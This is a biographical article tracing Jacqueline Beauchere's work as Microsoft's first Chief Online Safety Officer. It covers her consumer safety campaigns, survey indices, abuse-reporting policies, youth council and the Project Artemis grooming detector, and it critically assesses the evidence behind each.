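# Jacqueline Beauchere's career in online safety at Microsoft

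## From journalism and law to consumer safety at Microsoft, to early 2013

Jacqueline F. Beauchere is an online safety executive. She worked at Microsoft from December 1999 to 2021 and became its first Chief Online Safety Officer (COSO) in March 2013. Since September 2021 she has been Global Head of Platform Safety at Snap, the company that runs the messaging app Snapchat. At a technology company, online safety means protecting people from harm on the internet, including fraud, bullying and sexual exploitation. The related field of computer security protects machines and the data on them.

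Beauchere's career is notable mainly for her 2013 appointment, an early case of a large technology company giving online safety its own senior officer. Stephen Balkam, chief executive of the Family Online Safety Institute, had proposed some years earlier that every technology company and the White House should have one. When Balkam (2014) interviewed her a year into the job, in *Microsoft's chief online safety officer reflects on first year in role*, she still wished for more counterparts at other companies. The institute's recent biography, *Jacqueline Beauchere, MBE*, credits her with being the first such officer in the industry. Beauchere once sat on the institute's board, so the claim is not fully independent.

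Beauchere took a non-technical route to the post. Both of her Microsoft jobs on record before 2013 were in marketing and communications, and before those she had been a reporter and a lawyer.

### News, law and the move to Microsoft

Beauchere spent 12 years as a correspondent and "Editor in Charge" in real-time financial news. An earlier biography, the Family Online Safety Institute's *Jacqueline F Beauchere*, places her "most recently" at Reuters America in New York. She then practised law privately in New Jersey, New York and Washington, D.C. Her biographies repeatedly describe her as a "second-career lawyer", which confirms that journalism came first. She holds a dual bachelor's degree in international relations and journalism from American University in Washington and a law degree, cum laude, from Seton Hall University in Newark, according to a Digitally Connected biography from about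 2013.

The World Economic Forum's *Jacqueline Beauchere*, a later version, describes her news career as "primarily" with Reuters America, while the older biographies say "most recently". Neither wording identifies another news employer, and none of these biographies gives dates for her years in news or law. The first firm date is December 1999, when she joined Microsoft.

What Beauchere did when she first joined Microsoft is unknown. SecurityWeek's news report *Microsoft Names Chief Online Safety Officer* counted the new post as her fourth at the company but described only two earlier ones, the first beginning in 2004. The missing job, which none of her published biographies mentions, most likely filled the years from 1999 to 2004, though it could have fallen between the two known posts.

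The missing job may also have involved safety. In *Meet Our Head of Global Platform Safety*, a post for Snap, Beauchere wrote of "more than 20 years working in online safety at Microsoft". She left in 2021, so that work would have begun by 2001. But she may have been loosely describing her whole time at the company. SecurityWeek's date of 2004 is more specific and is tied to a job title.

### Consumer safety at MSN

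Beauchere's title was Senior Marketing Manager, MSN Safety & Security. MSN was Microsoft's consumer internet business, with a web portal, email and messaging. According to SecurityWeek, Beauchere led a company-wide programme there to educate consumers about spam, phishing, identity theft, privacy and children's safety online.

That list fairly represents what consumer online safety meant in the 2000s. Spam is unwanted bulk email. Phishing uses messages made to look as if they come from a bank or another trusted sender to obtain passwords or card numbers. It often leads to identity theft, in which a criminal uses someone's personal details to take money or credit in that person's name. Children's safety covered problems from bullying to the most serious problem in the field, child sexual abuse material, which is images or video of the sexual abuse of children.

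Beauchere's recollection of the period in the Snap post explains why a marketing manager was in charge of this work. She wrote that spam and phishing called for awareness-raising because the risks were "socially engineered", meaning that the attacker exploits a person's trust rather than a flaw in the software. A security update can't stop someone from typing a password into a convincing fake page. By her account, social media later brought a greater need for safety features inside the product and for moderation of what people post.

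The earliest dated example of her safety work is a press event on phishing at the National Press Club in Washington on 31 March 2005. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, held it with Microsoft and the National Consumers League, an advocacy group. Identity theft had topped the FTC's consumer complaints in 2004, and phishing had just entered the League's lists of leading scams for the first time. Beauchere appeared with Aaron Kornblum, a Microsoft attorney for internet safety enforcement. According to Microsoft (2005), Kornblum announced that the company was filing 117 lawsuits in federal court in Seattle against alleged phishers. The defendants were all "John Does", whose names Microsoft did not yet know. Its lawyers hoped to use the cases to connect scams around the world and find the largest operators.

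The rest of the event was consumer education, which was Beauchere's side of the work. The three organisations told people to distrust unexpected requests for personal information, not to click links in such emails, and to check with the company by calling a number they had looked up themselves. Microsoft's press release quotes Kornblum, the FTC's Lydia Parnes and the League's Susan Grant, but does not record what Beauchere told the audience.

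In May 2007, the polling firm Harris Interactive surveyed 2,482 US adults online for Microsoft and found that 17 percent had fallen for at least one internet scam. Of those victims, 81 percent admitted doing something that led to the crime, such as opening an email that looked legitimate. Microsoft's *Media Alert* (2007), which publicised the results, also reported that 58 percent of respondents had little or no knowledge of current threats. Microsoft acknowledged that the sample was not random, and it used the figures to offer journalists an interview with its own expert. The figures are therefore better evidence that Microsoft framed the problem as one of uninformed users than of how common fraud was.

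### Trustworthy Computing

The expert offered in 2007 was Adrienne Hall, then senior director of communications and marketing for Trustworthy Computing, the part of Microsoft that Beauchere moved to next.

Trustworthy Computing began at Microsoft with an email that Bill Gates sent to all full-time employees on 15 January 2002. The year before, two worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, had struck Microsoft products. The worms, Code Red and Nimda, led some customers to reconsider using the company's web server, as the security engineer Michael Howard recalled in Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022). Craig Mundie, an executive who reported to Gates, wanted the company to concentrate on security, privacy, reliability and business practices. Gates agreed, and his email told employees that trustworthy computing was now the highest priority in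 all their work and that they were to choose security when they had to decide between adding features and fixing security problems.

The Register, a technology news site, reprinted the memo in full in *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002), with a preface mocking Gates's example of progress, a change to the Outlook email program. The site complained that Microsoft had made the change only after years of public humiliation, and said that if this was Gates's idea of a job well done, the memo was a "PR smokescreen". Microsoft did build an organisation around the memo's idea. Scott Charney, who later led it, wrote in Microsoft's *Looking forward trustworthy computing* (2014) that a central group was responsible for driving the initiative through the company.

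The memo contains little about consumer safety in Beauchere's sense. Gates wrote about outages, flaws in code and control over personal data, but not about children or con artists. He hoped software would eventually be secure enough that customers would never worry about it. By the spring of 2011, however, Microsoft's guide for policymakers, *Building Global Trust Online*, had a safety section alongside those on security and privacy, with papers on child exploitation, cyberbullying, gaming, social networking and young people's use of mobile phones.

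This newer branch of the programme asked customers to pay more attention. Waldo Kuipers, a corporate affairs manager at Microsoft New Zealand, argued in a tenth-anniversary article that public awareness of software updates and scams could prevent the vast majority of malware infections. Kuipers also insisted that Trustworthy Computing was "not about marketing assurances or slogans", although by then Microsoft had endorsed a slogan and Beauchere had been promoting it.

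The exact date of her move to the group is not on record. Beauchere (2010) signed *Stop. Think. Connect*, a post on Microsoft's policy blog dated 4 October 2010, as "Director, Trustworthy Computing Communications – Privacy & Online Safety", the earliest known dated use of the title. She therefore moved between 2004 and October 2010. She was still signing as director of Trustworthy Computing Communications on 28 December 2012, in a post on Microsoft's blog about a US and European commitment to a safer web for children.

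Her posts give some idea of the job's range. In June 2011 she wrote about a White House honour for a Microsoft online safety video. In the last three months of 2012 she covered online fraud, a safety contest for teenagers and the hazards of holiday shopping. SecurityWeek described the work as outreach and communications to individuals, governments and academics. None of this indicates that she set rules for Microsoft's products, one difference from the later COSO post.

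### STOP. THINK. CONNECT.

In an October 2010 post, Beauchere announced the slogan STOP. THINK. CONNECT. The idea was for companies and government agencies to give the public one message about online safety instead of dozens. President Obama's Cyberspace Policy Review had called in May 2009 for a national awareness campaign similar to Smokey Bear's on forest fires. The National Cyber Security Alliance, a non-profit on whose board Beauchere also served, and the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry coalition against online fraud, organised the private sector's side.

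Beauchere wrote that the work started with a request from the White House, but according to the National Cyber Security Alliance's launch press release, *STOP.THINK.CONNECT*, the Anti-Phishing Working Group was already recruiting organisers in March and April 2009, before the review came out. The simplest reading is that an industry project was already under way and the White House gave it a public purpose.

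Members then spent about a year on meetings, focus groups and polling. The research firm Heart + Mind Strategies surveyed 1,007 US adults online in May 2010; 96 percent felt a personal responsibility to be safer online, and 61 percent thought much of online safety was within their control. The coalition unveiled the result of this work in Seattle in October. In Microsoft's *October kicks off cybersecurity awareness month* (2014), Beauchere put the founding membership at 25 large companies and seven government agencies or departments. The companies included Google, Facebook, Visa and Walmart.

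A year after the launch, Microsoft explained that the three words stood for a sequence. People should learn about the risks before going online, then watch for warning signs and consider how their actions might affect their own and their family's safety, and only then enjoy the internet with more confidence. At the launch, Microsoft made a modest contribution, agreeing to feature the message on its safety education page, while Facebook donated 35 million advertising impressions.

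Beauchere wrote in her post that she had worked on industry-wide messaging before, and that such efforts usually started, stopped and fell through, mainly for lack of leadership and money. She expected this one to last. It was still running in 2014, when she was promoting it and called it one of the most successful public-private partnerships in operation. The polling cannot show whether it changed anyone's behaviour, because it took place before the launch and measured attitudes.

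### The Computing Safety Index

A year later Beauchere's group tried to measure behaviour directly. Microsoft released the first Microsoft Computing Safety Index on 27 October 2011, based on research in Brazil, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States (Microsoft, 2011). Each respondent received a score from 0 to 100, with higher scores for taking more protective steps.

Next TV's *Microsoft Releases First Annual Computing Safety Index* described how Microsoft grouped the steps into three weighted tiers. "Foundational" steps included running a newer operating system, keeping antivirus software current and leaving the firewall on. "Technical+" steps included using privacy settings and limiting the information one shares. "Behavioral" steps included creating strong passwords, keeping to reputable websites and learning about identity theft.

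The average score across the five countries was 34. The United States scored 37, second to Brazil. Microsoft placed both figures in a middle band for people who had the basics covered but could do more. That band ran from 20 to 79, so almost any plausible national average would have fallen within it. The company's launch announcements did not give the weights or the number of people surveyed, which makes the headline score hard to interpret.

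Researchers also asked Americans whether they used certain protections, then helped them check. About 55 percent said they used automatic updates, but 85 percent had them on. For firewalls, the figures were 50 and 79 percent. People were better protected than they knew, presumably because the software ran these protections automatically. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Microsoft Measures Consumer Online Safety Awareness*, an account of the launch event, likewise noted that "set and forget" protections were common and that those requiring continuing effort were less so. These gaps also cast some doubt on the rest of the index, because people's answers about passwords or oversharing, which are much harder to verify, may be no more accurate.

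In a post for the launch, Beauchere called the index a "report card" on the industry (Microsoft, 2011). She wrote that people used tools that made protecting themselves easier, but were less alert to risks from their own social behaviour, and that most admitted they were indifferent to their online reputations. She placed more responsibility on the individual when she spoke to Next TV. She told the site that Microsoft had supported a comprehensive federal privacy law since 2005, but that she favoured industry self-regulation for education, and that the research showed consumers accepted much of the responsibility themselves. Microsoft had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and its own firewall and update figures are at least as strong evidence for protections that require no action from the user.

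The index was to come out every October, but the second edition appeared in February 2013. For this much larger edition, Microsoft (2013) surveyed more than 10,000 people in 20 countries and regions and added a separate score for mobile devices. The average for personal computers was again 34, but the sample included 15 more countries, so comparing the two averages reveals little about change over time. Fifty-five percent of respondents reported multiple online risks, while 16 percent said they took multiple steps to protect themselves. Beauchere, now Microsoft's "incoming chief online safety officer", commented on the results for the company.

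## The first Chief Online Safety Officer, 2013 to 2016

Adrienne Hall, by then general manager of Trustworthy Computing, announced Beauchere's appointment in a company blog post, most likely in December 2012. SecurityWeek's report on the news is undated, but it linked the appointment to Beauchere's thirteenth year at Microsoft, and she had joined in December 1999. SecurityWeek also reported that she would keep her communications job until March 2013. By 29 May 2013 she was signing posts on Microsoft's policy blog as Chief Online Safety Officer.

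In the passage SecurityWeek quoted, Hall called Beauchere "the company's first" Chief Online Safety Officer. Later in 2013, Beauchere wrote in an article for the online safety non-profit ConnectSafely that the title "may be new for the company—and the industry". The unqualified claim that she was the industry's first comes from her later biographies.

### The proposal and the post

The idea of such an officer began outside Microsoft, as a proposal for government. In December 2008 the Family Online Safety Institute asked the incoming Obama administration to put a National Safety Officer in the office of the new chief technology officer. NetFamilyNews reported this as one of four requests. The others were a yearly White House summit, a national council for internet safety and a $100 million programme of research and education.

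Balkam, chief executive of the Family Online Safety Institute, extended the idea to companies in an article for HuffPost, suggesting that 2011 might become "the year of the Chief Safety Officer". He wanted one person, ranking alongside the heads of privacy and security, to build safety into everything a company did and sold and to get engineers to weigh a clever design's risks as well as its appeal. The proposal for a government post made less progress. In 2016 the institute was still asking for one in the White House, which it now called a Chief Online Safety Officer, the title Microsoft had used.

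According to the Family Online Safety Institute's earlier biography of Beauchere, in this job she created online safety policy for all of Microsoft and made sure it was implemented. She also had "influence over" the safety features of consumer products and dealt with outside audiences, such as governments, charities and the public.

The second duty falls short of what Balkam had in mind, because its wording lets her argue for a feature but leaves the decision with the people who build the product. It is also not known whether Microsoft treated her post as equal to that of Brendon Lynch, who was already its chief privacy officer.

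### The first year

Beauchere began with what she called a "listening tour". She told Balkam that in her first 45 days she spoke to more than 85 people inside and outside Microsoft about their work on online safety and their views of it. By the March 2014 interview, the company had a new internal Online Safety Policy, with accompanying standards and procedures.

Beauchere said these documents "formally codify" much of what Microsoft had been doing for two decades. Writing practices down can matter in a company of Microsoft's size, because a team that has never heard of a custom can still be held to a written rule. The rules did not necessarily become stricter, and she did not tell Balkam what they required.

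She also called two large internal meetings about family and safety. She argued that the two subjects overlap only in part. Many people who go online are not part of a traditional family, so a discussion of safety need not involve families. But whenever Microsoft's staff discussed families and technology, she wanted them to discuss safety too.

The main outside pressure that year came from Britain, where Prime Minister David Cameron gave a speech in July 2013 calling for the removal of child sexual abuse material from the web. He then held a summit to review the industry's progress, where Microsoft announced new processes and technology to stop such material spreading through its search engine, Bing. Beauchere described these events to Balkam as part of her external work that year, but did not say what role, if any, she had in the changes to Bing.

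Her work with the public is much easier to trace. By February 2014 Microsoft was running a monthly series under her name called "#MSFTCOSO POV", which combined the company's stock symbol, the initials of her job title and the abbreviation for "point of view". The posts Microsoft listed for that year covered good online habits, differences between millennials and baby boomers, students' use of technology and Microsoft's tribute to the singer Lady Gaga's "Born Brave" youth campers. This was close to what she had done as a communications director, and the main change in her new job was the policy work.

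Balkam asked what challenges she had faced, and the only one she named was time. She said everyone wished for faster progress, but Microsoft had to make "the right decision for right now" and adjust it as technology changed. He did not press her on any particular product or failure. The interview ran on Microsoft's own blog. It is a good source for how she understood the job, but not for judging how well she did it.

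### Safety as risk management

Beauchere defined online safety as a form of risk management. She told Balkam that the aim was to help people get the most out of the internet while reducing illegal, inappropriate or illegitimate content, contact, conduct and commerce, which she called "The Four Cs". Roughly, content is what people see, contact is who can reach them, conduct is how they and others behave, and commerce is what others sell them or cheat them out of. The list covers both a pensioner who loses money to a fake shop and a child whom a stranger approaches in a game.

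She explained the reasoning more fully in *Online ‘safety’ as a state of being*, a Microsoft post of 11 November 2013. The month before, she had attended the Internet Governance Forum, a United Nations meeting on internet policy, in Bali. Her Microsoft colleague Kim Sanchez was speaking on a panel about vulnerable children when someone in the audience asked, perhaps not quite seriously, whether the internet was free of risk. Beauchere joined the argument that followed.

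Beauchere argued that people should stop using words like "safe", "secure" and "private" because they describe absolute states that nobody can reach online. She preferred "safer", and thought a company that guaranteed complete safety was "setting itself up for failure". A young Dutch delegate told her the next day that he usually disliked discussions about semantics but thought this one was important.

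She offered four steps instead of a guarantee: survey the landscape, evaluate the risks, decide how much risk to accept, and choose how to manage it. For example, a ten-year-old might ask to play an online game on the family's console. A parent surveys the game and finds cartoon violence, voice chat with strangers, players who insult one another and a shop that takes real money. The parent judges that a surprise bill is fairly likely but bearable, and that an adult stranger befriending the child is unlikely but could be very serious. The parent might then accept the violence and the occasional rude remark, but not private conversations with strangers. To manage the remaining risks, the parent restricts chat to approved friends, puts a password on purchases and teaches the child how to block and report other players.

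Beauchere would have accepted another family drawing the line elsewhere. She wrote that individuals and families "need to decide for themselves how they want to engage".

Families do most of the work of protecting children in online games, but they have the least information. A parent can restrict chat only if the console has a setting for it. Parents can also only guess how often adults approach children in the game, whereas the company running it has the reports and the account records.

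Beauchere did want companies to help by providing "simple, easy-to-use tools", and she described Microsoft's part as technology, awareness campaigns, partnerships and educational material. The goal was for safer habits to become second nature, like locking doors and wearing seatbelts. The seatbelt comparison fits her case awkwardly, because drivers had to learn to buckle up only after manufacturers had put belts in cars, and in many countries the law required manufacturers to fit them and drivers to wear them. In her post, Beauchere gave governments the role of encouraging economic growth through innovation.

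No critic appears to have put this objection to her directly, but British policy has since moved towards it. Writing about the Online Safety Act of 2023, the Children's Commissioner for England said technology companies would need to check for risks to children in how their platforms work, what their algorithms recommend and even how the companies govern themselves. That would make companies responsible for much of the surveying and evaluating. Beauchere's policy and product duties at Microsoft already implied that some of this was the company's job, but she gave it little attention in her advice to the public.

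### Reporting abuse: the posts of 2015 and 2016

Three posts that Beauchere wrote between July 2015 and August 2016, on "revenge porn", sextortion and hate speech, show more clearly what Microsoft would do for a user who had already been harmed. Microsoft's blog now lists her 2015 posts under a later title, Global Digital Safety Advocate, but a note at the end of each of the three posts gives her title at the time as Chief Online Safety Officer.

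She wrote all three posts as "we" and did not say in any of them who at Microsoft had decided what to remove. Reporters took the news from her posts. In *Microsoft makes it easier to erase traces of revenge porn*, for instance, Darrow (2015) credited her only with disclosing the policy. She very probably contributed to these measures, since her job included writing policy for the whole company, but the public record establishes only that she announced them.

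Beauchere disliked the term "revenge porn", which refers to sharing intimate images of someone without that person's consent. On 22 July 2015, in *‘Revenge porn’*, she announced a web page where victims could report such images. Worldwide, Microsoft would remove links to reported images from Bing's search results and cut off access to the images themselves if they had been shared on OneDrive, its file storage service, or Xbox Live, its gaming network. People could already report images, but the new page gave them a dedicated and simpler way to do it.

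Microsoft could not take down an image on someone else's website, and Beauchere said that removing a search link leaves the content on the internet. The company acted only when a victim contacted it.

SiliconANGLE (2015) reported that Microsoft was joining Google, which already removed such links from its search results, and that Twitter and Reddit were also taking action. Beauchere's post had recommended Without My Consent, a group that campaigned for victims. Its *Official Statement* (2015) welcomed the page as "necessary and thoughtful".

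A year later she published some results. Microsoft received 537 requests in the first six months and accepted 338 of them, or 63 percent (Microsoft, 2016). It refused the other 199, and said this was mostly because they did not concern non-consensual pornography. The figures don't show how many images or victims the requests involved.

The page also seems to have been hard for some people to find or use. The form had been available in 38 languages since September 2015, but the first non-English requests did not arrive until April 2016, from Germany and the Netherlands. Microsoft also made a video to show victims how to find the "source" address of an image, which it needed to remove the link from Bing quickly. The company was still revising its approach in September 2024, when Courtney Gregoire, now its Chief Digital Safety Officer, wrote an update on intimate image abuse for Microsoft's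 blog.

In sextortion, someone obtains intimate images of a victim and threatens to publish them unless the victim complies with demands, often for more images. The offender may be a former partner or a stranger with a false identity. Beauchere's Microsoft post *‘Sextortion’*, of 18 August 2015, directed victims to the company's general abuse form and to the page launched the month before, which dealt with images that someone had already shared. The post contained no new policy. Victims who had only been threatened would presumably have had to use the general form, and Beauchere did not explain what Microsoft would do about a threat.

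Most of the post was about research by Thorn, a non-profit that develops technology against child exploitation, and the Crimes Against Children Research Center. They were running an anonymous online survey of people aged 18 to 25 who had been targets of sextortion. In the early results, victims often had not told the company whose service the offender used. The most common reason was that they "did not think it would help", followed closely by shame or embarrassment.

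Beauchere responded, "Reporting can help." She gave no figures for what happened after a report, and none were yet available for the July page. The survey was still recruiting volunteers, including through her post, so its early results cannot show how common this reluctance was among victims. Even so, they point to a serious weakness in a system that starts only when a victim reports, because a better form does not help people who stay silent out of shame or because they expect nothing to come of reporting.

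On 26 August 2016, in Microsoft's *New resources to report hate speech, request content reinstatement*, Beauchere announced a form for reporting hate speech. Users could report content that promoted hatred based on age, disability, gender, national or ethnic origin, race, religion, sexual orientation or gender identity. She wrote that Microsoft's principles and policies were not changing, and that the company would continue to use "notice and takedown", which means reviewing content after someone complains. The form was meant to make those reviews faster and better.

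The form covered services that host what Microsoft's customers post or send: Xbox Live, Skype, Outlook, OneDrive, the document site Docs.com and the presentation tool Sway, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft makes it easier for users to report racist, sexist, homophobic* (2016). It did not cover Bing, so people could not use it to ask for a hateful website to be removed from search results, although victims of "revenge porn" could ask Microsoft to remove links to images. TechCentral.ie's *Microsoft makes it easier to report hate speech on Xbox* (2016) noted that Microsoft lacked the social reach of Facebook or Twitter, where far more people were likely to see such material.

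A report did not guarantee removal. Reviewers would look at the context and decide what to do about the content and the user's account. eWeek's *New Microsoft Tool Enables Users to Report Hate Speech on Its Services* quoted Beauchere as saying that not everything a person finds offensive is hate speech and that Microsoft "may choose to take no action", a warning that is not in her blog post.

Microsoft introduced a second form the same day for customers who thought the company had taken down their content by mistake and wanted it restored. Beauchere conceded that "we're not perfect" at such decisions. By November 2017, according to Microsoft's *The importance of reporting concerns about online content and conduct* (2017), customers could also use a form to appeal the closure of an account.

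## Civility research, a second title and the move to Snap, 2016 to 2026

Microsoft's reporting forms helped people after someone had harmed them. In her last five years at the company, Beauchere wrote much more about prevention, especially about persuading people to treat one another better online. She promised a "focus on digital civility" for 2017 in the title of her last 2016 post in Microsoft's archive. By digital civility she meant safer, healthier and more respectful online interactions among all people.

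Beauchere (2019), in *US Chamber of Commerce Digital Empowers Summit focuses on innovations*, traced the campaign to Microsoft's computing safety research of 2010 to 2012, the years of the Computing Safety Index. A high score was good on that index, which measured the steps people took to protect themselves, but bad on the newer Digital Civility Index, which measured what had happened to them.

### How the index worked

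Every year from 2016, Microsoft surveyed teenagers aged 13 to 17 and adults aged 18 to 74 about the risks they had faced online. By 2019 the survey covered 21 risks in four groups (listed in Microsoft, 2020). The behavioural group included bullying, trolling and hate speech, and the sexual group ranged from unwanted messages to sextortion. The reputational group covered damage to a person's reputation and "doxing", the publication of someone's private details. The "personal/intrusive" group included unwanted contact, discrimination, extremist recruiting, fraud and "swatting", in which a hoax emergency call sends armed police to the victim's home.

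Microsoft used the answers to give each country, and all the countries together, a score between 0 and 100. Beauchere compared it to golf, where the lower score wins.

Her posts do not give the formula for the index, but it was probably the percentage of people who reported at least one of the 21 risks. Microsoft's *Teens say parents share too much about them online* (October 2019) reported that 66 percent of teenagers had faced at least one risk at some point, and Microsoft later gave the teenagers' index for the same survey as 66.

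If a country's score was the percentage of people surveyed who reported at least one risk, the index measured how widespread bad experiences were, not how serious. A country where 300 of 500 people reported a risk would score 60. Someone who once lost money to a fake online shop would add as much to that score as someone whom classmates bullied every night, and the score would stay the same if the bullying got worse. The word "civility" also fits the index loosely, because people can commit fraud while being polite.

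Microsoft surveyed about 500 people per country. According to a Microsoft summary, half of the respondents in 2021 were teenagers, a far larger share than in the population. The number of countries also kept changing, from 14 in 2016 to 25 in 2019, 32 in 2020 and 22 in 2021.

### The results of 2020 and 2021

In a post for Microsoft on 10 February 2020, Beauchere reported an index of 70, the worst since the survey began. The average for the first three years had been 66. The new figure came from a May 2019 survey of 12,520 people in 25 countries. The United Kingdom did best with 52, followed by the Netherlands with 56, while Colombia, Peru and South Africa all scored 80 or more. Respondents most often blamed incivility on arguments about physical appearance and politics, and two-thirds said most of it happened on social networks.

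In the next results, which Microsoft (2021) released on 8 February 2021, the index improved to 67. The survey covered 16,051 people in 32 countries in April and May 2020, the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic. The teenagers' score improved from 66 to 63 and the adults' from 72 to 71. Beauchere credited responsible behaviour by teenagers and, in some regions, a feeling of solidarity. About a quarter of respondents thought the pandemic had made people more civil online. But three risks were at their highest recorded levels. Hate speech was at 20 percent, up from 16 in 2016, and discrimination was at 15, up from 10. Hoaxes, scams and fraud were at 31 percent, up from 28 when Microsoft first asked about them in 2017.

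Beauchere's final post for Microsoft, *Positive online civility trends reversed one year into the pandemic*, published on 19 July 2021, drew on responses from 11,067 people in 22 countries. Thirty percent said that civility had worsened because of Covid-19 and 17 percent that it had improved, compared with 22 and 26 percent a year earlier. People who saw a decline outnumbered those who saw an improvement in 18 of the 22 countries, and the reverse was true only in Colombia. The share who saw people helping one another fell from 67 to 56 percent, while the share who saw people taking out their frustrations online rose from 60 to 67 percent. One of the few improvements was that the share who had noticed false and misleading information fell from 67 to 60 percent.

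Microsoft held back the index from that survey until February 2022, after Beauchere had left. Microsoft's *Online civility improved in past year and is the best it’s been* (2022) reported a score of 65, two points better than the year before. Seven months earlier, the company had used the same survey for a headline about civility getting worse. The two headlines are compatible, because the earlier one was based on people's impressions of the pandemic and the later one on their reports of risks, but anyone who read only one of the announcements would have been misled.

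### How far to trust the figures

The index also moved in ways that are hard to explain. Newcomb (2019), in *Microsoft Study Claims the Internet Is Getting More Civil*, reported that the US score had fallen ten points in a year, to 51. It rose to 60 in the next survey, then fell to 56. If the index counts people who have ever encountered a risk, it should change slowly, because past experiences still count. Swings of that size more likely come from differences in who answered. Even a random sample of 500 people can miss the real figure by about four points in either direction.

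Seven of the 32 places in the 2020 survey had not been in the 2019 one, and Microsoft did not say in its announcement how much of the three-point improvement remained without them. Some of the questions may also have changed over the years. The share of teenagers who turned to a parent for help rose by 32 percentage points between the second and third surveys. Microsoft called this "impressive", but families rarely change that fast, and a new question or set of answer choices seems a more likely cause.

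The same percentage could refer to different groups in different announcements. In November 2020 Microsoft wrote that 20 percent of respondents had been the target of hate speech. Three months later it wrote that 20 percent of those who had encountered an online risk had been "exposed" to hate speech, which may mean that they had merely seen it. If the second version is correct, about 13 percent of everyone surveyed had been exposed.

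Writing in Fortune, Newcomb was openly sceptical that the internet was becoming more polite. Newcomb noted that the survey measured perceptions, and that 27 percent of people had cut back on social media and blogs because of the negativity, four points more than the year before. Newcomb suggested that people might find the internet more civil because they were using it less.

Microsoft paid for the research, chose the risks and wrote the announcements. It had little to lose from a finding that social networks were the worst places, since none of its services had the reach of Facebook or Twitter. Its main remedy was the Digital Civility Challenge, a pledge to be kind, tolerate opposing views, think before replying to a post and defend themselves and others under attack. Beauchere's 2020 post linked to best practices for technology companies but, like her earlier advice on risk, left most of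 the work to individuals. Half of the people in her survey expected companies to produce tools and policies that would encourage respect and punish bad conduct.

The survey is more convincing on questions that only the respondent can answer. In 2019, for example, 42 percent of teenagers said they had a problem with their parents posting about them on social media, and 11 percent called it a big problem. Microsoft used the result to advise parents against sharing details such as a child's full name, date of birth or address, which a criminal could use for identity theft.

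### The Council for Digital Good

Beauchere also tried to learn from teenagers in person. In April 2017, Microsoft announced its first Council for Digital Good, made up of 15 teenagers from 12 US states (Microsoft, 2017). It chose them from hundreds of applicants, who had sent in essays or videos about their lives online and their opinions of Microsoft. The company wanted to teach the teenagers about online risks and hear their ideas for making the internet safer and more enjoyable.

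The members were already thinking about bullying and hate speech when Microsoft (2017) introduced them that June. Isabella, from Washington state, described an incident in which students at her school had misused technology. The school responded with a class on digital citizenship, but she thought teaching students earlier could have prevented the incident.

The council met for two days that August at Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond, where the programme included "speed-mentoring" with employees. The council finished in July 2018 with a public event in Washington, D.C., where members showed their projects, and a private meeting with the first lady, Melania Trump. Beauchere met some of the members again in May 2019, at a White House event for the first anniversary of the first lady's Be Best campaign on children's well-being.

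Microsoft opened applications for a second council in January 2021, this time for an 18-month programme (Microsoft, 2021). In April, it named 13 members from eight states and the District of Columbia (Microsoft, 2021), though by July Beauchere gave the number as 12. Because of the pandemic, the members were to meet by video each month and hold a four-day virtual summit in August. Microsoft hoped to hold an in-person event in autumn 2022. Beauchere left for Snap when the programme had about a year left.

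Former members spoke warmly of the first council. Katherine Choi, by 2021 a computer science student, said it had opened doors to different careers and research. Jacob Sedesse was grateful that adults had taken his early experiences of the internet seriously. The benefit to other users is less clear, because Microsoft's accounts describe summits, projects and meetings but give no example of a product or rule that the company changed on the teenagers' advice.

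The idea of a youth council outlasted Beauchere's time at Microsoft. The company's *Uplifting and empowering young people for an AI future* (2025) described the 2017 council as a first for the industry and announced an AI Futures Youth Council for teenagers from the United States and Europe.

### Artificial intelligence and child protection

In November 2019 Beauchere attended a roundtable at the Royal Palace in Stockholm on using artificial intelligence to fight the sexual exploitation of children. The World Childhood Foundation, which Queen Silvia of Sweden had started 20 years earlier, hosted the event. Microsoft published Beauchere's account, *World Childhood Foundation marks 20 years with focus on AI* (2019), on 6 December. Speakers told the 60 participants that reports of child sexual abuse videos to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children had risen 541 percent in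 2018.

Although the subject was AI, most of the conclusions concerned institutions. Participants wanted governments to do more and align their approaches. They complained that law lagged well behind technology and academic research. They also wanted adults to recognise children as people with rights, including a right to privacy, and not only as "objects in need of protection".

Beauchere gave a talk on a new method for detecting grooming, in which an adult befriends a child to abuse or exploit them. The method searched past chat conversations for signs of grooming. It began at a hackathon that Microsoft hosted in November 2018, and engineers from Microsoft and three other companies spent the next 12 months developing it. Microsoft planned to give it away in 2020.

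Detecting grooming is harder than the task performed by PhotoDNA, Microsoft's best-known child protection tool, which finds copies of images already identified as abuse. A grooming detector has to assess conversations that nobody has reviewed. Any mistake could send an innocent private chat to a moderator, and some of those chats would belong to the children whose privacy the roundtable wanted to protect. Beauchere gave no error rates in her post and did not discuss this conflict between detection and privacy.

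Microsoft released the method in January 2020 as Project Artemis. Engadget's *Microsoft releases a free tool to fight online child abuse* (2020) explained that it rated each conversation, and that companies could use the ratings to decide what human moderators should read. Thorn, the non-profit whose sextortion research Beauchere had promoted in 2015, handled the licensing. Microsoft was already using the method on Xbox, according to BusinessWorld's *Microsoft releases chat scanner to detect child sex predators*. Microsoft has since removed the text of its announcement (Microsoft, 2020) as out of date.

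### The change of title

Courtney Gregoire wrote that announcement, and BusinessWorld called her Microsoft's chief digital safety officer. By then Beauchere's title had very probably changed from Chief Online Safety Officer to Global Digital Safety Advocate.

Microsoft's blog is misleading evidence for when Beauchere received the Advocate title. It prints the title beside her posts from as far back as May 2015, but it appears to put a writer's latest title on all their posts. For instance, it labels a December 2015 post by Courtney Gregoire "Chief Digital Safety Officer", yet Microsoft's *How PhotoDNA for Video is being used to fight online child exploitation* (2018) still introduced Gregoire as an assistant general counsel in the Digital Crimes Unit. Her Internet Governance Forum biography, *Ms. Courtney Gregoire*, likewise lists her as leading that unit's work on crimes against vulnerable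 people from 2015 to 2019.

Judging by the notes at the end of her posts, Beauchere's title most likely changed between mid-May and early October 2019. According to one note, she was still Chief Online Safety Officer "at the time of writing" on 14 May 2019. Her posts on parents' oversharing, dated 9 October 2019, and on the Stockholm roundtable, from December, have no such note. Microsoft would have had no need to add one once the title on the page was correct.

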